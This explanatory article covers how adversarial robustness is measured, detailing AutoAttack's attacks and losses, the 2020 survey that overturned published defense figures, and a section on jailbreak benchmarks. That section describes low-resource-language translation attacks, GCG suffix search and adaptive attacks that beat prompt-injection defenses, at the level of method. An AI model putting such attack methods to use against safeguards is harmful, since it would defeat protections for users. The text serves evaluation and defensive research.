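# AutoAttack, RobustBench and the search for a standard jailbreak test

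## What does a robustness evaluation measure, and why does it so often overstate?

AutoAttack is a program for testing whether an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, keeps giving the right answers when someone tampers with its input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, so the result does not depend on the skill of whoever runs it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank classifiers from many laboratories in the same way. Researchers who build defenses for language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no such common test, though several groups have tried to supply one. Images are the easiest case for seeing what such a test can establish, because the terms are exactly defined.

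An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that a change hardly visible to a person could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this as the sum of many small changes. If a model scores an image by a weighted sum of its n pixel values, changing each value by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each change is too small to see, but n runs to thousands, so the total can be large. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the same idea to a neural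 network, using the sign of the gradient in place of the sign of the weights. The gradient lists how fast the model's error rises as each input value changes. A single step of this attack made a handwritten-digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

How robust a classifier is depends on what the attacker may do, and a threat model states this in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the goal is usually any wrong label, and the attacker can usually make only small changes. Under an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, for example, the attacker may alter every colour value in the picture, but none by more than 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's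 weights and can compute gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only outputs. In either case, Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defense may keep a small, replaceable secret, such as random numbers drawn fresh for each input, but its design counts as public. They concede that tiny pixel changes are a poor match for real threats, but they keep the limit because it is precise enough to measure against, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

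The best-known white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one. It starts at or near the original image x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss, α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. The attack is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying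 on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from networks with either ordinary training or adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated as the network trains, and other people's defenses later turned out to behave differently.

### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

What an evaluation tries to estimate is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier f still gets right under every perturbation the threat model allows. For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a set Δ of allowed perturbations, the definition in Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, amounts to

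robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of images i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ)

Robustness is a claim about every allowed change to an image, and there are too many to check one by one. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. Even an attacker who keeps to whole steps has 17 choices for each of these 3,072 values, which makes roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images around a single photograph. Methods that avoid checking each candidate are also limited. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, and presents an algorithm that can do it for small networks. No known method solves all NP-complete problems in a time that stays manageable as the problems grow.

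So evaluators run an attack that searches a tiny part of Δ. If the attack finds an adversarial example for an image, that image is removed from the count. Otherwise the image stays in, even if an adversarial example exists and the attack missed it. The measured number is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a bad attack makes it too high.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 test images right, attack A breaks 40 of them, and attack B breaks 30. The classifier's robust accuracy is 60% under A alone and 70% under B alone. But only 15 images are broken by both, so together the attacks break 55, and the robust accuracy is at most 45%. A third attack might break the rest, so it could even be zero. An attack ensemble runs several different attacks on the same inputs and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same method, taking the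 worst case for each image before averaging. Many papers had instead averaged each attack separately and reported the lowest average, which would be 60% in this example.

The gaps between attacks can be far larger than that. On one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, Croce and Hein measured 89.48% accuracy under an improved PGD with the usual loss, which alone would have suggested a very strong defense, but 0.00% under a second version with a different loss.

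Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed perturbation can change the answer on particular images. This bound is usually far below the accuracy measured under attack, but occasionally the two are close. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, a proof guaranteed 93.32% and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between those figures. The network's inventors had measured 96.38%.

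### Gradient masking and the broken defenses

Before 2020, attacks often failed because of gradient masking, in which a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the model more robust. For example, a defense might coarsely round every pixel value before passing the image to the network. A small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding only when computing the gradient.

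In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for this effect in nine defenses presented at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as robust to white-box attacks, though without a proof. Seven depended on it. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, some with the trick just described and others, where the defense relied on randomness, by averaging gradients over many runs. They also listed signs that an attack is malfunctioning. A many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and a white-box attack should beat a black-box one, so if either does worse, it is malfunctioning. An attack is also malfunctioning if it cannot reach 100% success even with unlimited changes to the image.

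A year later, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines that mainly call for adaptive attacks, which are designed or modified to counter the particular defense, because people had tuned existing attacks only against existing defenses. Many of their other recommendations are simple checks, such as doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves, or trying at least one attack that uses no gradients. They warned against treating the checklist as a guarantee, because a completely ineffective defense could probably pass every item.

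*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that almost no defenses had an adaptive evaluation in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and got around every one. The defenses' inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients deliberately. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input can change which values are kept and make the loss jump. Its inventors had run their attacks for 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points, which smooths out the jumps, and the accuracy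 fell to 0.16%. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### Jailbreaks, judges and attack success rate

The same question later arose for language models, in vaguer terms. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task.

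Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that robustness is much less precisely defined for text than for images. Whether an image classifier gave the wrong label is a matter of fact, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Image evaluations also limit how much an attacker can change the pixels, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would prove nothing by getting a new label. That reason doesn't carry over to text, where a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the input was, so nothing comparable restricts what the attacker may type.

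A jailbreak benchmark therefore starts from a list of behaviors, each of them one harmful request that an attack tries to get fulfilled. A judge decides whether an output counts as a success. It may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another language model. The result is an attack success rate (ASR), and papers differ in how they count it. In the common version that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out, the attack gets up to K responses per request, and

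ASR = (1/n) × (number of requests for which the judge accepts at least one of the K responses)

The score then depends on K, the number of attempts per request. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time scores about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. It found that the new attack had drawn 392 responses per request and the old one only one. Because the two scores measure success over different numbers of attempts, the gap between them is not evidence that the new attack is better.

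Judges add their own errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A judge that checked only for the absence of refusal phrases put the attack's success rate at 96.0%. A language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing put it at 2.7%. The team read 50 final responses from one of the target models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Language models are not dependable judges either. In the human audit behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), leading language-model judges did no better than chance, on average, on the kinds of output that adversarial testing produces.

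Nor is it enough for a judge to be equally accurate on every model. If α is the true success rate, the expected measurement is

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge accepts and FPR the share of failures it accepts by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both truly give way half the time and a judge that is right on 80% of the outputs of each. Say that on the first model the judge accepts 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures, and on the second 90% and 30%. The first model then scores 46% and the second 60%, though they are equally safe.

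For image classifiers, measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness, because a weak attack can miss failures but nothing in the test adds false ones. This bound doesn't hold for language models. Weak attacks still miss failures, but a lenient judge can also count failed attacks as successes, and nobody can tell which error is larger without checking the judge.

### Stored prompts, fixed algorithms and tailored attacks

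The more of an attack stays the same from one target to the next, the weaker it is likely to be. A stored-prompt suite is a list of attack texts that evaluators replay unchanged against every model. It takes few resources to run and gives every model the same test. But the prompts are ones that worked on earlier models, and a developer can block those particular texts without fixing the underlying weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) replayed a benchmark's stored attacks against two prompt injection defenses and found success rates as low as 1%. A search adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

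A fixed-algorithm suite stores procedures for generating attacks instead of the attacks themselves. PGD with fixed settings is the simplest case. It runs the same code on every classifier, but it uses the gradients of the classifier under test, so the images it produces are specific to that classifier. AutoAttack is also a fixed-algorithm suite, and it is parameter-free, meaning that Croce and Hein set all the internal constants in advance so that the user has nothing to tune. Greedy Coordinate Gradient is a fixed algorithm for language models that searches for a string of text to append to a request. It is a fixed-algorithm test if it is run afresh on each model. If someone saves the strings it found on one model and replays them on others, it becomes a stored-prompt test, which is much easier to pass.

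In an adaptive attack, someone studies the defense and builds or changes the attack to suit it. This differs from an adapting attack, a general program that adjusts itself based on the target's responses, without a person redesigning it for each defense. Adaptive attacks are the most demanding test and the hardest to standardize, because the result depends on who did the work and how long they spent on it.

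In 2020, researchers already disagreed about whether a fixed algorithm could replace attacks built by hand for each defense. Croce and Hein had noticed that even papers trying to follow the guidelines got their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a protocol that works without fine-tuning for every new defense. They offered AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues thought the fine-tuning was what mattered. The two approaches gave different results on the k-winners-take-all defense. AutoAttack reduced a classifier's robust accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, which was enough to refute the claim. The hand-built attack had left 0.16%, though it may have been run on a different trained copy.

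## How does AutoAttack work?

AutoAttack runs four attacks on a classifier, one after another. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, and each tries to increase a different loss. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Square Attack recolours random patches of the image and uses no gradients.

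### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and the best one varies between classifiers. Croce and Hein ran PGD with the same loss and several step sizes on dozens of defended models. On a CIFAR-10 classifier by Wang and Zhang (2019), steps of ε/10, where ε is the largest allowed change to a pixel value, left 54.84% robust accuracy, while steps of 2ε left 35.15%. On a different classifier, the small steps were the stronger attack, leaving 45.46% robust accuracy compared with 50.03% for the large steps. Using small steps on both would have overrated the first classifier's robust accuracy by almost 20 percentage points.

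A fixed step can also make PGD cycle through the same points. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) studied images that PGD fails to break. The gradient often keeps pointing out of the allowed range and the projection keeps pulling the image back to the edge, until the attack alternates between the same two points. Each step depends only on the current image, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path until its iterations run out. Stopping the attack as soon as a point recurs saves up to 96% of the computation and gives exactly the same result.

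Auto-PGD changes both the step and its size. In the notation used earlier for PGD, each iteration computes

zₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + αₜ · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

The point z is where ordinary PGD would go next. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. This technique, called momentum, steadies the early iterations, when the steps are very large.

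Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. Suppose ε is 8 colour levels on the 0–255 scale and a pixel value starts at its original level. If the first gradient points down, the projection stops the 16-level step at 8 levels below the original (−8). If the second gradient points up, ordinary PGD would jump from −8 to +8. Auto-PGD takes 0.75 of that jump and adds 0.25 of the previous move, so it moves to −8 + 0.75 · 16 + 0.25 · (−8) = +2.

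Auto-PGD reconsiders the step size only at certain checkpoints. If pⱼ is the fraction of the iterations completed at checkpoint j, then p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

Each stretch between checkpoints is therefore 3 percentage points shorter than the last, until it reaches the minimum of 6. With 100 iterations the stretches last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

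1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

In the first stretch, the step size passes condition 1 only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raise the loss. Condition 2 catches cycles. A loop of four steps up and one down would pass condition 1, because 80% of its steps raise the loss, but it would never reach a new highest loss.

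Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also continues from the image with the highest loss so far. The large early steps explore the whole allowed range, and the small later ones refine the best point found. If the step size halves at all eight checkpoints, it shrinks from 16 colour levels to a sixteenth of a level. The checkpoints scale with the iteration budget, so a run of 1,000 iterations takes large steps for at least the first 220. Croce and Hein found that longer Auto-PGD runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher final loss, whereas PGD with a fixed step levelled off early regardless of how many iterations remained.

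Researchers disagree about how much stronger this makes the attack. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On average, though, it left 54.00% robust accuracy, only slightly below the 54.84% left by the best single version. Doldo and colleagues report that Auto-PGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD, and sometimes does worse. The stronger argument for Auto-PGD is that it removes the need to guess the step size. On the Wang and Zhang classifier, PGD's results ranged from 35.15% to 54.84%, while Auto-PGD reached 36.58% with the same loss and no tuning.

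### Why the usual loss can fail

The loss matters more than the step size. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. To turn the logits z into probabilities it computes pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓ CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ

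where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so this is the same as

∇ₓ CE = Σ pᵢ (∇ₓ zᵢ − ∇ₓ z_y)

Every term in the gradient is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class. If the classifier gives the right class a probability close to one, all these probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

Suppose there are three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. Then p_y = 1 / (1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.87, and the factor 1 − p_y is about 0.13. Multiplying every logit by 10 preserves their order for every image, so the classifier's predictions and robustness don't change. But 1 − p_y falls to about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. The gradients of the logits grow only tenfold, which offsets very little of that decrease.

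Under an ℓ∞ bound, PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient does no harm unless the computer's limited precision distorts it. In single precision, the usual format, the nearest number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away. A probability that differs from 1 by only 2 × 10⁻⁹ therefore rounds to exactly 1, and the correct class no longer contributes to the gradient. If the original logits grow a hundredfold instead, the probabilities of the wrong classes are around e⁻²⁰⁰ or less, so small that the computer stores them as zero (underflow). The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD does not move. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) names rounding and underflow as main reasons why attacks with cross-entropy overstate robustness.

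This explains why the classifier mentioned earlier kept 89.48% accuracy under one loss and 0.00% under another. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked the same defense using ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, and it kept 90.2% accuracy. They then divided all its logits by a million, which doesn't change its answers, and repeated the attack. Accuracy fell to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step.

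Cross-entropy has another weakness, unrelated to scale. It rises as the correct class becomes less probable, but an attack succeeds only if some other class becomes more probable than the correct one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows two altered versions of one image. The attack fails with the first, where the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and its closest rival 20.24%, and the loss is 1.196. It succeeds with the second, where the correct class has 34.74% and the rival 57.45%, but the loss is only 1.057. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore choose the first version, which fails. This problem affected 1.5% to 3% of images in the paper's tests.

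### The difference of logits ratio

For the other version of Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −( z_y − highest wrong logit ) / ( largest logit − third-largest logit )

The numerator is the correct class's lead over its closest rival, which the attack has to eliminate. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and for 50, 30 and 10 it is −20/40, also −0.5. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant leaves the loss unchanged for every image, so the gradient doesn't change either. Adding a constant to all the logits also makes no difference.

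The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive when a wrong class has the largest logit. The formula uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest in its place, the numerator and denominator would be equal for every correctly classified image. The loss would then stay at −1, leaving no gradient to follow.

An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of DLR. It avoids most of the problems with cross-entropy, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits. In Croce and Hein's comparison, it was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better. Average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD across the 43 models was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR therefore strengthened the attack far more than the automatic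 step size did.

Yu and colleagues object that DLR discards information because it uses only a few of the logits. They prefer to keep cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the gap between the top two. Logits of 5, 3, 1 and logits of 50, 30, 10 then both become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the factor 1 − p_y is about 0.33 in either case. They then derive the best scale, rather than fixing the gap at 1, and report stronger attacks than with DLR on three standard image datasets.

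AutoAttack uses DLR in a targeted form, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( largest logit − average of third- and fourth-largest logits )

The new denominator again prevents a constant loss, because with the old one, the numerator and denominator would be equal if the target ranked third. AutoAttack runs this attack once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. That covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only nine of 999 in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes.

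Any wrong label counts as a success, so the attack doesn't have to reach its target. The targets mainly send each run in a different direction. Five untargeted runs from random starting points left the Wang and Zhang classifier with 36.58% robust accuracy, while nine targeted runs left it with 29.73%. Croce and Hein kept the cross-entropy version untargeted because it is widely used and did best against defenses that rely on randomness.

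### FAB

PGD looks for a wrong label anywhere within the allowed range. FAB instead looks for the nearest one, however far away it is. It treats the boundary between two classes as if it were flat near the current image. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the distance to the boundary with class i is then approximately

| zᵢ − z_y | / ‖ ∇ₓ zᵢ − ∇ₓ z_y ‖₁

where the bottom is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries in the gradient. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and this sum is 100. The boundary is then about 0.02 away on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is roughly 5 colour levels. Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies the top and the bottom by 10, and the distance stays the same. The scaling that defeats cross-entropy therefore has no effect on FAB. On the classifier that kept 90.2% under PGD, FAB left 0.3% without any rescaling.

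FAB then repeatedly moves the image slightly past the nearest estimated boundary, with a pull towards the original image to keep the perturbation small. If the label changes, FAB records the result, shrinks the perturbation to 90% of its size and continues from there, so that it moves along the boundary towards the original. Finally, it searches the straight line between the original and the best adversarial example for an adversarial point even closer to the original.

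FAB estimates a distance for each image, so one run gives the robust accuracy for every ε, while PGD needs a new run for each. AutoAttack tests one ε at a time, so it doesn't need results for every ε, and it counts FAB's result only if the perturbation is no larger than the ε being tested. FAB is useful to AutoAttack because it searches differently from PGD.

The original FAB computes a gradient for every class at every iteration, which is impractical for 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore runs a targeted version that uses only the boundary between the correct class and one target class at a time, again with nine targets.

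### Square Attack

Square Attack needs only the classifier's scores, so it is a black-box attack. It uses random search, one of the simplest optimization methods, which makes a random change, keeps it if it helps, and otherwise undoes it (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, *Square Attack*, 2019).

The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour channel by ε. At each iteration, it picks a square at a random position and, in each colour channel, shifts the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original image. It keeps the change if the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score shrinks. The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

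Andriushchenko and colleagues chose these changes because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually alter almost every pixel value by the maximum allowed, so trying smaller changes would waste queries. They also observed that the networks common in image recognition, which process an image through small filters, are especially sensitive to stripes and to squares of uniform colour.

The squares start large and get smaller, much like the steps in Auto-PGD. AutoAttack's first squares cover 80% of the image, so on a CIFAR-10 photograph, which is 32 pixels wide, they are 29 pixels wide. The schedule for shrinking them is designed for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops after 5,000 without compressing the schedule, so it never uses the smallest squares.

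### The ensemble

AutoAttack first discards the images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. It then runs four attacks in order: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, targeted Auto-PGD with DLR, targeted FAB and Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images that all the earlier ones failed to break. This saves time and, apart from random variation, does not change the final count, because an image broken by any attack counts as broken regardless of the order. The accuracy printed after each stage is cumulative, so comparing the attacks with each other requires running each one separately on all the images.

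Croce and Hein did this for the Wang and Zhang classifier, which gets 92.82% of the unaltered test images right:

| Attack | Budget per image | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 69.62% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 29.73% |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 29.10% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 66.77% |
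| All four together | | 26.93% |

Wang and Zhang had reported 66.9% accuracy under attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy or Square Attack alone would have seemed to confirm that figure, but the other two attacks show that it was far too high. Those two leave almost the same accuracy but do not break exactly the same images. Of the 10,000 test images, 2,910 survive FAB and only 2,693 survive all four attacks, so the other attacks broke 217 images that FAB missed.

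Using different attacks also protects against one of them failing completely. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack with tests on about 50 models. At worst, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 percentage points behind the best attack on the same model, Square Attack was 70 behind, and FAB was 59 behind. Targeted DLR was the most dependable, always less than 12 points behind. But it was not the best attack on the k-winners-take-all defense, whose loss jumps with every small change to the image. Targeted DLR left 32.34% of images correctly classified there, and FAB did not break any. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left 20.44% and did the most to lower the ensemble's result to 18.50%.

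On many other classifiers, the variety of attacks adds almost nothing. For one adversarially trained model near the top of the survey, targeted DLR alone left accuracy at 59.54% and the full ensemble left it at 59.53%, a difference of one image. Doldo and colleagues similarly note that on ImageNet, ordinary PGD usually comes within 1% of the full ensemble's result with much less computation. The extra attacks are still worth running because a tester can't tell in advance whether a new defense will behave like these models or like k-winners-take-all.

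AutoAttack takes a lot of computation. Each iteration of Auto-PGD takes one forward pass through the network, to compute the logits, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Each iteration of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Testing an image that survives all four attacks takes about 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, so the most robust classifiers take the longest to test.

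Some researchers run a shortened version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, uses only a quarter of the test images and omits FAB, on the grounds that it posed no threat to the models tested. The paper reports that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. A gap of this size is harmless for comparisons within the paper, where every model is tested the same way, but it could change the order of closely ranked models on a leaderboard.

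### What "parameter-free" means

Users of AutoAttack choose only the type of bound and the value of ε. The attacks have many other constants, which keep the same values for every model and every image collection. In Auto-PGD, they include the momentum of 0.75, the 75% threshold, the initial step of 2ε and the three numbers that determine the checkpoints. FAB has its 90% shrinkage and the strength of its pull towards the original image, and Square Attack has its initial size and its schedule.

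These values worked well on the defenses of the time but may not suit a new one. For instance, Croce and Hein found that PGD with a constant step of 2ε sometimes beat Auto-PGD on models that mask gradients. They suggest that such large steps make PGD work more like a random search, which suits these models better than careful gradient ascent.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls the number of iterations the only free parameter left in AutoAttack, and the standard version fixes it at 100. A larger attack budget can change the result considerably. When Croce and Hein increased Square Attack from 5,000 queries and a single run to 10,000 queries and ten restarts on the k-winners-take-all defense, the accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, although they measured the lower figure on only 500 images.

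AutoAttack uses the same fixed budget on every image it has not yet broken, however hard the image is to break, which can be inefficient. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes an attack that uses the images it has already broken to choose promising starting directions for others, and stops early on the hardest ones. On each of nearly 50 defended models, it reached lower robust accuracy than existing methods, using about a tenth of the iterations on average.

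*AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the documentation published with the code, describes three main versions of the attack. The standard version, which is the one described here, dates from August 2020, when Croce and Hein replaced the untargeted forms of DLR and FAB with targeted ones. The "plus" version runs both forms and adds restarts. The "rand" version is for classifiers with random components. It averages 20 gradients at each step and uses only Auto-PGD, with cross-entropy and with untargeted DLR. FAB is unsuitable for these classifiers because its adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. The user selects the version, but since September 2021 the code has automatically checked for cases that the standard version may not suit, including randomness in the classifier.

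## How did AutoAttack and RobustBench become the standard test for image classifiers?

AutoAttack's reputation began with the survey in which Croce and Hein introduced it. They ran the same attacks on classifiers from 35 recent papers and found that nearly all the published robustness figures were too high. Later the same year, RobustBench turned the one-off survey into a leaderboard that anyone can enter.

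### The 2020 survey

The defenses came from leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. Croce and Hein attacked the inventors' own trained networks where possible, and otherwise trained new ones with the inventors' code. The survey left out some defenses because several research groups did not reply or had neither a model nor code to share.

Most of the survey covered 49 deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same image. Researchers had trained 43 of them to resist ℓ∞ changes and six to resist ℓ₂ changes. An ℓ₂ bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. AutoAttack ran on every test image, except for ImageNet, where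 it ran on 1,000.

For 48 of the 49 classifiers, AutoAttack left a lower robust accuracy than the inventors had published. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. The exception was a classifier by Qin and colleagues (2019). They had published 52.81% and AutoAttack left 52.84%, a difference of three images in a test set of 10,000. They had run a form of PGD from 180 starting points for 200 iterations each, or up to 36,000 iterations per image. The three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack use at most 1,900 iterations per image in total.

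The largest gap was on a digit classifier by Taghanaki and colleagues (2019), which had a published robust accuracy of 64.25%. AutoAttack reduced that to 0%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also reached 0% on its own, while Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss left 30.50%.

The errors also changed which defenses looked best. The survey included 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at 8/255. A classifier by Zhang and Xu (2020) had the highest published figure, 68.7%, but fell to 36.45% under AutoAttack and ranked 17th. The classifier with the second-highest published figure, 66.9%, dropped to 22nd. A classifier by Carmon and colleagues (2019) ranked first under AutoAttack with 59.53%, only about three points below its published figure. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues also lost three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Seven other defenses had higher published figures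 than that network but turned out to be less robust. Anyone choosing a method to build on from the published figures could easily have picked one that was worse than this older baseline.

The defenses that held up best were variations on adversarial training, and the leading ones also used additional training data. A simpler test would have missed many of the failures. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone reduced accuracy below the published figure for only 21 of the 49 classifiers. The targeted version with the difference of logits ratio loss did so for 45, FAB for 39, and Square Attack for 17, including all nine digit classifiers.

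These results show that AutoAttack was stronger than the tests most researchers had run on their own defenses. They don't show how close its estimates were to the true robust accuracy, which was unknown for almost all the classifiers, so Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimal test. It refutes a defense if it removes most of the defense's accuracy, but a defense that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

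Croce and Hein also tested six classifiers with random components, three of them at two perturbation sizes, for nine tests in all. Such a classifier can give different answers to the same image, so they averaged the results over five runs. They also modified Square Attack to keep a change to the image only if it helped on average over 20 passes through the network. All nine results were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points and three by more than 25. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net, a defense that Tramèr and colleagues also broke by hand, fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

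The largest drop in this group was from 47.6% to 9.92%, on a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues (2020). Croce and Hein got this result by attacking a related version in which randomness had little influence, then reusing the resulting images on this one.

### RobustBench's rules

A survey goes out of date as soon as someone publishes a new defense, and by 2021 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. Earlier attempts to track defenses had problems. Contests in 2017 and 2018 found the best defenses at the time, but then closed. The website RobustML collected claims and outside evaluations but ran no attacks itself, and too few people submitted evaluations. DEEPSEC, a benchmark that ran many attacks on many defenses, reported averages over the attacks when it should have reported the worst case, and it allowed excessively large perturbations.

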